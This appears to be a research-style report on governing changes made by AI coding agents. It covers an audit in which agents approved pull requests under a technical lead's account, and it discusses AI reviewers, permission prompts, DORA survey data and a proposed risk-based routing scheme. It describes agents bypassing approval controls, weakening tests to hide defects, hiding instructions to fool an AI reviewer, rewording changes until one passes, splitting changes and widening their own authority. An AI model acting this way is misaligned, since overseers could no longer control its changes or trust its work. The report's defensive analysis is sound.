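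The audit covers one small firm over about two weeks of full enforcement, so the 27% doesn't show how common the practice is in general. Manji also held the account under study, directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and managed the two engineers whose views the audit includes. Still, the findings are unflattering to Manji, and most of the counts come from GitHub's records and saved commands rather than memory. The underlying problem would affect any team whose agents use people's accounts.

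### Separate identities and protected settings

Manji mainly proposes giving agents their own accounts, so that the record shows when one has acted. This is not enough by itself, because a GitHub account that can open pull requests can also review them. The team should therefore list only people as code owners and require a code owner's approval for every merge. Agents could still write, comment and merge, but their approvals would not meet this requirement. Only people should be able to change the protection settings.

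A record of who made the decision would also have to come through a channel that agents cannot use, because an agent that can write "the technical lead approved this" can write it even when it is false. Manji also recommends that teams define what an approval means. At Bashi, one engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody fixed a misleading figure, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

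Three days after the audit period ended, Bashi's agents were still using the lead's account, so Manji's proposal had not been tried. Its drawback is that every change would again wait for a person. A firm could require an owner's approval only for its more important files and let an AI approve changes to the rest under its own name. The firm would then need to protect the approval policy as well as the code. With Claude Approvals, for example, an agent that can merge into the main branch could widen its own authority unless changes to the policy file need a person's approval.

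### Whether one AI can check another

Suppose Claude Code changes the online shop's delivery threshold and Claude Approvals approves the pull request. Whether this separates duties depends on whose identity each agent uses, whether the agents judge changes differently, and who is accountable for the result.

Separate identities are the easiest part. Both products provide them, and they help the record accurately show who approved a change. As Manji points out, SOC 2 calls for controlled approval but does not prescribe review by two people, so a firm could openly describe AI approval as its control and let the auditor judge it. Bashi's records instead suggested that a second person was involved, when there may not have been one.

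GitHub does not count a developer's approval of a change that Copilot wrote at that developer's request, but it announced no rule against Copilot's reviewer approving work by Copilot's coding agent. Unless another rule prevents it, a company could refuse the developer's approval and accept a second Copilot agent's, even though that agent is no more independent of the code than the developer is.

Two agents with separate accounts may still make the same mistakes. Suppose a coding agent leaves a serious fault in 50 of every 1,000 changes, and a reviewer with unrelated weaknesses catches 80% of the faults, so 10 get through. If half of the faults instead come from an assumption that the reviewer shares, such as that all prices include tax, the reviewer misses those 25. It still catches 20 of the other 25, so 30 faults get through.

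A reviewer built on another company's model might share fewer of the coding agent's assumptions. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a pilot on 20 paired tasks in which a model from a different provider reviewed a coding agent's finished work. It reports that such reviews can reveal important problems. This supports getting a second review, but 20 tasks are too few to show how much the choice of provider matters.

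Anthropic's own experience is weak evidence to the contrary. Claude writes most of the Claude Code team's code and also reviews it, yet the share of changes the team reversed fell. This suggests that Claude's reviews of its own code are of at least some use. But a team reverses a change only after noticing a fault, and faults that both author and reviewer miss are the most likely to go unnoticed.

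A model might also favour code that resembles its own. A fair test would give it sound and faulty code from several models, without naming them, and compare how often it approved the faulty code from each. GitHub published no such test with its announcement, and Anthropic's figures on reversals can't be used to measure this bias. Until companies test for it, they have little basis for assuming that a model reviews its own code impartially.

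The information a reviewer has may matter as much as the model it uses. Both of Bashi's engineers told Manji that review helped when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values. One found a test that had passed in the automated checks but failed in three out of five runs on the engineer's own machine. An AI reviewer that runs the software could find problems like this even if it used the same model as the code's author.

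Accountability is harder to automate. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay by a software developer, argues that if machines cannot be accountable, people must be able to understand what they produce. That would rule out approving code that no person can understand, however good the AI reviewer is. A less demanding answer is for a person to decide in advance which changes the AI may approve, and to answer for the consequences. Organisations already accept responsibility in advance when they authorise a standard change.

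That person must be independent of the author, or the separation fails. In a small team, one developer could write the approval policy, tell an agent what to build and let a second agent approve the result. The record would contain two identities, but one person would have controlled the whole change. If somebody else sets the policy and the developer cannot alter it, the AI reviewer does restrain the developer, as an automated test does. It still probably would not satisfy a rule that requires a second person, and EU financial firms would have to show that it meets their duty to keep approval independent.

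An AI reviewer also differs from a colleague as a defence against fraud, because it has no motive to join a scheme but can be easier to fool. A dishonest developer could hide instructions to the reviewer in the pull request, or keep rewording a fraudulent change until it passed. If the reviewer had a 90% chance of catching each version independently, ten attempts would give the developer a 65% chance of getting one through. A colleague would probably become suspicious after the second attempt. The failed attempts would leave a record, but it would help only if somebody checked it.

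### Actions that never reach a pull request

A pull request review by a person or an AI covers only the code an agent submits. While writing that code, the agent may also run commands, read passwords or contact outside services, and the code may show no sign of this. Many agents therefore ask the developer for permission before taking such actions.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The share of respondents who often approved an action without close review was highest for internet access and connected tools, at 36%, and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%.

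Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make respondents more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably wasn't just that heavy users hear of more problems and approve more requests. Respondents working on safety-critical systems were also laxer than others about six of the seven types.

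The respondents were volunteers recruited through social media and a paid survey site, and they reported their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Approving a harmless request without close review can also be reasonable, such as when an agent asks to run the same test for the tenth time. But care in reviewing an agent's code and care in approving its requests don't always go together, though developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less casual about approving four of the riskier types of request, including destructive commands and changes to live systems.

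*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that in one week of command-line sessions, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, asked permission for 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. As with the CABs' 93% approval rate, this high rate does not prove that nobody was paying attention. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned the requests off from the start.

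Amazon responded by adding an AI reviewer here too. It approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers the rest to the user, which should leave people with fewer requests and more reason to read each one. If the reviewer wrongly allows an action, investigators will need a record of what the agent did. Only 20% of respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

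## What the cases share and what they imply for routing agent changes

Most of the evidence on change approval concerns changes that people wrote. Coding agents can submit far more changes than people and repeat one mistake across many of them, so only some of that evidence applies to their work. The part that applies supports sorting agents' changes by how much damage a failure could do and making a named person responsible for each type.

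### The cases side by side

| Case | Who approves | Which changes | Distance from the work | What the evidence measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA's surveys, 2014–2019 | A board or senior manager | All production changes, or "significant" ones in 2019 | Outside the team | Respondents' accounts of speed and failures |
| Puppet's survey, 2020 | Committees and several levels of management | Changes in general | Mostly outside the team | Respondents' accounts of efficiency, failures and confidence |
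| Forrester's survey, 2020 | A CAB | Every change | Outside the team | Correlations with availability and failure rate |
| The FCA's review | CABs | Major changes | Mostly outside the team | Firms' records of approvals and incidents |
| Swedbank, 2022 | A CAB that nobody consulted | Changes outside the service window | Outside the team | The damage from one incident |
| ING's risk models | People, with a score to advise them | Changes with a ticket | Varies | How well scores picked out changes that caused incidents |
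| Meta's risk score | The score holds changes back, and a manager may allow exceptions | The riskiest code changes | No person at first | Share of incidents among the changes held back |
| Amazon's reported rule | A senior engineer | AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Not reported | No published results |
| Copilot and Claude | An AI reviewer under its own name | Those a team's policy allows | Reads the code, but may share the author's model | For Claude, reversals on one team |
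| Bashi AI | Agents using the technical lead's account | 71 of 263 changes | Sometimes under the same person as the author | Who sent each approval |

None of these cases shows how often the approved changes would have failed without approval. Meta's randomised trial of extra reviewers came closest, but it measured risk scores rather than incidents.

Approvers outside the team are more independent, but they are usually slower and know the code less well. At Bashi the approving agents answered quickly, but some worked for the same person as the agents that wrote the code.

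Enforcement matters regardless of where the approver sits. At Swedbank, at Bashi and reportedly in Amazon's outage of 5 March, a person or an agent bypassed an existing control.

The organisations differ most in how they choose which changes get attention. Some boards reviewed every change, the FCA's firms judged importance for themselves, Meta used predicted risk, and Amazon reportedly went by who wrote the change, which is a less efficient guide than the importance of the system. They also count failures differently, so their failure rates can't be used to judge whose approval process works better.

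### What carries over to agents

The findings on delay apply to agent-written changes with little adjustment, because a queue grows the same way whoever wrote the changes in it. The failure to find any benefit from boards is weak evidence that they don't help with human-written changes, and it is weaker for agent-written ones, because agents fail in somewhat different ways.

Volume is the most obvious difference. *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figures of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 in September. The rise at Spotify was smaller. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*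 (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report from the toolmaker JetBrains in which teams complained of pressure on reviews.

A board that meets for two hours a week can give 20 changes six minutes each. If agents raise the number to 400, each change gets 18 seconds. Keeping the six minutes would take 40 hours of meetings a week, or 240 hours of staff time for a board of six. At Anthropic's September rate, even a two-hour meeting every day would allow only a quarter of a second per change. To keep both the two-hour weekly meeting and the six-minute reviews, 380 of the 400 changes would have to be routed elsewhere.

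Agents also repeat their errors. A developer who misunderstands a tax rule will probably get it wrong in one place, but an agent with the same misunderstanding can put it into 40 services in an afternoon. The failures then happen together, which an average failure rate does little to predict. Repetition can also help reviewers, because they can read one edit carefully instead of hurrying through 40 if a program confirms that the other 39 match it.

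After a rejection, a developer may take a day to rework a change, while an agent can resubmit it in minutes. That speed is useful if the agent has fixed the problem, but it also makes it easy to keep varying the change until a reviewer misses the fault.

Finally, an agent has no job or reputation to lose, so review can act as a deterrent only through the person who is accountable for the agent's work.

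### DORA's findings on AI and instability

DORA's 2024 and 2025 surveys both found that delivery was less stable where people used more AI. In the 2024 survey, as Alenezi summarises it, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput (the volume and speed of changes) and a 7.2% fall in stability. DORA suggested that AI might be making each batch of changes larger.

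In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), 90% of respondents used AI at work. The link between AI adoption and throughput had turned positive, but the link with stability had not. RedMonk (2025) quotes the report's statement that AI adoption "is currently associated with increasing instability", and Harvey writes in *DORA 2025* that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability.

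These correlations are self-reported and have the same weaknesses as DORA's results on approval. A team that was already struggling might have adopted AI to catch up. The survey is also weak evidence about coding agents. The technology writer Jennifer Riggins said in Coelho's interview that 61% of the developers surveyed had never interacted with one.

DORA will not run a 2026 survey that could update the result. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA announced the pause in early September and said it wanted to work faster than an annual survey allows. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a model of costs and returns that includes a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking AI output. It warns that testing and change approval must scale with the volume of code. InfoQ (2026) notes that the sample calculator uses a planning assumption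 that the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, which adds $344,000 to the cost of downtime. DORA expects the early instability to pass.

### A simulation of AI's effect on delivery

Alenezi's simulation offers some explanations for the surveys' results, but its results follow from its assumptions rather than from observations of real teams. Alenezi assumed that AI writes a change in 40% less time, but that the change is 50% larger and has 35% more defects per line, and that reviewers are 20% less likely to notice each defect. These values are based partly on related studies, but nobody has measured them directly.

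When AI wrote three-quarters of the changes, the failure rate rose from 23.5% to 31.4% in a team with weak tests and infrequent releases, and from 1.8% to 3.2% in a team with strong tests and several releases a day. The largest cause in both teams was faster writing, which put more changes into each release. When the number of changes could not grow, the failure rate still rose, by 6.1 percentage points in the weak team and 0.7 in the strong one. Once AI wrote everything, the weak team's reviewers could no longer keep up, and the average wait for a review rose from 2.8 hours to 72.

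In the simulation, smaller changes and better automated tests reduced the extra failures. Adding reviewers shortened the wait but prevented almost no failures. This last result may not hold in practice, because the simulated reviewers are equally attentive however long their queue is, and real reviewers probably are not.

The model also covers agents that repair failed tests. Alenezi assumed that in 15% of cases the agent hides the defect, for instance by weakening the test. Under that assumption, the strong team's failed deployments rose from 0.31 to 0.41 a week, because a good set of tests catches more defects and so gives the agent more to hide. When Alenezi varied the assumptions, agents lowered the strong team's failure rate in every run where they hid fewer than 5% of defects, but in only 2.5% of runs where they hid 20% or more. An organisation that lets changes merge on passing tests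 alone should therefore prevent agents from editing those tests.

A single company would struggle to confirm any of this from its own records. Alenezi estimates that detecting a rise of about four percentage points in the failure rate would take around 50 teams.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that adding more AI reviewers would make up for the shortage of human ones. The study compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager agent divided a programming task among eight coding agents. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between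 safety and cost.

Teams of agents made less safe choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. Review by paired agents, fellow coders or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not reliably close it either.

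Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 points across the five models, though the effect varied by model. Combining a lead with a shared document of safety requirements raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy. Agents in ordinary teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix harm they noticed outside their own part of the work. In a statistical analysis, these habits accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents, but they explained less in a second task, a news recommender.

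The study covers only Claude models, and it measured a choice between competing goals rather than failures in a live service. The safety lead was also an agent that could repair the code, so the result does not show that sign-off from a senior person would help. It does suggest that several AI approvals of separate parts are a poor substitute for one party that must test the whole and can fix it.

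### An illustrative routing scheme

DORA and ITIL both recommend matching scrutiny to risk. The scheme below assigns each of the 400 changes that the online shop's agents produce in a week to one of four routes. The weekly numbers and review times are assumptions.

| Route | Changes | Who authorises them | Number a week | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-authorised | Repeated types with a proven procedure | A named owner, once; automated checks then confirm that each change fits | 240 | 2 hours, for ten-minute checks of 12 chosen at random |
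| Ordinary | Everything not on another route | A colleague who did not request the change | 140 | 35 hours, at 15 minutes each |
| High-consequence | Money, access rights, personal data, deletions and the routing rules themselves | A named expert on that system | 18 | 13.5 hours, at 45 minutes each |
| Emergency | Action to restore a failing service | The engineer on call, who rolls back first | 2 | 2 hours, for reviews afterwards |

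In ITIL's terms, changes on the pre-authorised route are standard changes, and those on the ordinary and high-consequence routes are normal changes. Review across the three routes takes 52.5 hours a week in total. Reviewing every change for 15 minutes would take 100 hours, and a refund calculation would get no more time than a spelling correction. The CAB does not approve any of the 400 changes individually. It could publish the calendar of risky changes, settle clashes between teams and decide which types of change belong on which route.

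The emergency route follows ITIL's advice to restore the last trusted version first. An agent could start the rollback itself when errors pass a set level. Its proposed repair would then go through the ordinary or high-consequence route. A rollback can fail if the new version has already changed the data, for example by storing orders in a format the old version cannot read. The expert on a high-consequence change should therefore see the rollback rehearsed before release.

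### Three changes on their routes

An agent prepares an update to a dependency, outside code that the shop's software uses to format dates. Such updates are pre-authorised if the package is on an approved list, the new version is a minor repair release at least a week old, and the agent changes only the version number. The week gives other users time to discover a malicious release. If the tests pass, the change merges without review, and the system installs it on 5% of the servers before the rest. If the new version requires the agent to edit the shop's own code, the change moves to the ordinary route. The library that handles card payments is never on the approved list. For an urgent security repair, a colleague can waive the week's wait.

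Another agent changes how the shop calculates refunds on discounted orders. The edit is six lines long, but a mistake could send the wrong sum to thousands of customers, and rolling back the change would not recover the money. The change goes to the billing expert, or to a deputy if the expert requested the change. The approver runs last month's refunds through the old and new calculations and examines every difference, which is likely to reveal more than rereading the code. The shop then uses the new calculation for 1% of refunds for a day.

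A third agent is investigating late deliveries and proposes a one-line rule that would give it permission to read customers' addresses, which it currently lacks. The tests will almost certainly pass, because few tests fail when an account gains too many rights. The security expert might allow access only to postcodes and only until the evening. The agent must also be unable to change the rule directly on the live system, because that would bypass the pull request. If a faulty rule did expose the addresses, the engineer on call would restore the old rule within minutes and the expert would review the incident the next day, but anyone who had already copied the data would still have it.

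### Granting and withdrawing standard status

The safety of the pre-authorised route depends on the test a procedure must pass to qualify for it. Under ITIL's 2011 edition, a procedure can qualify after "one or more" successful uses, which is very little evidence if an agent might repeat it 240 times a week. A stricter test would require enough runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is probably below a chosen limit.

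Take 1.6% as the limit, the average number of incidents per change in the FCA's review. If a procedure fails 1.6% of the time, the chance that *n* runs in a row all succeed is 0.984ⁿ. The organisation needs the smallest *n* for which this chance is no more than 5%:

ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.984 ≈ 185.7

With 95% confidence, 186 consecutive clean runs put the failure rate below 1.6%. Showing that it is below 5% would take only 59 clean runs, while 1% would take 299 and 0.1% would take 2,995. A 1.6% limit is demanding compared with the rates DORA's 2025 respondents reported, since only 8.5% of them put their change failure rate at 2% or less. The comparison is rough because DORA and the FCA define failure differently.

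The calculation assumes that each run has the same chance of failing and that the runs are independent. Neither assumption holds well for agents. If one agent updates the same library in 186 services on one afternoon, the runs share nearly all their possible faults, so together they provide little more evidence than a single run. The runs should therefore cover different weeks, services and packages. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure, so a run should count as clean only after enough time for faults to appear, perhaps two weeks. The calculation ignores how severe a failure would be, so changes to billing stay off this route however many succeed.

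An organisation must also fix the starting date in advance. If it waits for any streak of 186 runs without a failure, a procedure that fails 1.6% of the time has a better than even chance of producing one somewhere in 1,000 runs. Good procedures can also fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 39% chance of completing 186 runs without a failure. More of these procedures would pass if one failure were allowed, provided there was no second failure in 295 total runs. This change reduces the overall confidence only to about 92%.

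| Event | What happens to the status |
|---|---|
| 186 clean runs from a date fixed in advance | The owner may grant it |
| One failure during those runs | The target rises to 295 runs, with no second failure |
| An incident that affects customers, money or data | The owner suspends it at once, and people review each change until they know the cause |
| A fault in the procedure itself | The owner corrects the procedure and the count starts again |
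| New permissions, weaker tests or a wider range of files | The count starts again |
| A new model version | The count starts again, unless the model has no influence on the change |

The last row will be unpopular because 186 runs take about 19 weeks at ten runs a week, and the vendor may release another model before then. But the clean runs are evidence about a particular agent following a particular procedure, and a newer model is not necessarily safer in every setting. In the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, fell furthest behind a single agent on the sepsis task and least far behind on the news recommender. A company could have the new version repeat past changes in a test environment and compare the results, which would catch some faults before the live count began. If a fixed script edits the version number and the agent only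 starts the script, the company can keep the old count.

A procedure that runs very often may need a less sensitive trigger for suspension. With a failure rate of 0.5%, ten runs a week produce about one failure every 20 weeks, but 400 runs a week produce about two failures a week. At the higher volume, suspending the procedure for each minor fault would leave it permanently suspended, so the owner should suspend it immediately only for serious faults, and for minor faults only when they exceed a set limit.

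### Misclassified, split and self-classified changes

A scheme like this can put a dangerous change on an easy route. A list of protected folders will not help if a file of display settings also contains the exchange rate that the shop uses to charge customers. Random checks find such errors slowly. If one in 100 pre-authorised changes belongs on a stricter route, 2.4 a week will be misrouted, and 12 random checks a week will find one about every eight weeks. It is safer to list exactly what may change under each pre-authorised type and send everything else to a colleague. A high risk score should also move a change to a stricter route, but because such scores miss many bad changes, a low score should never move one to an easier route.

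Splitting is harder to prevent, because small changes are also good practice. An agent could add a refund calculation that nothing uses yet, then add a setting to turn it on, and then switch the setting from "off" to "on". Each step looks harmless, but the last one changes what customers receive by editing a single word. A limit on the number of lines would encourage this. The route should depend on what the change can affect, and every pull request from the same task should take the strictest route that any of them needs. The expert could then review the calculation and the switch together, while the agent still submitted them in small pieces. Agents could evade this too if they could open new tasks for themselves, so a person should approve how any task that touches a high-consequence system is divided.

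An agent should not choose the route for its own changes, because it may have learned, without anyone intending it, that changes described as routine merge sooner. A separate program should choose the route from the files, permissions and data involved, and ignore the agent's description except where the agent asks for stricter review. Only people should be able to change that program's rules. The program should also count rejections by task, so that an agent cannot reset the count by closing one pull request and opening another. After two rejections, the task would go to the person responsible for the agent, who can read both failed attempts before deciding whether to allow a third.
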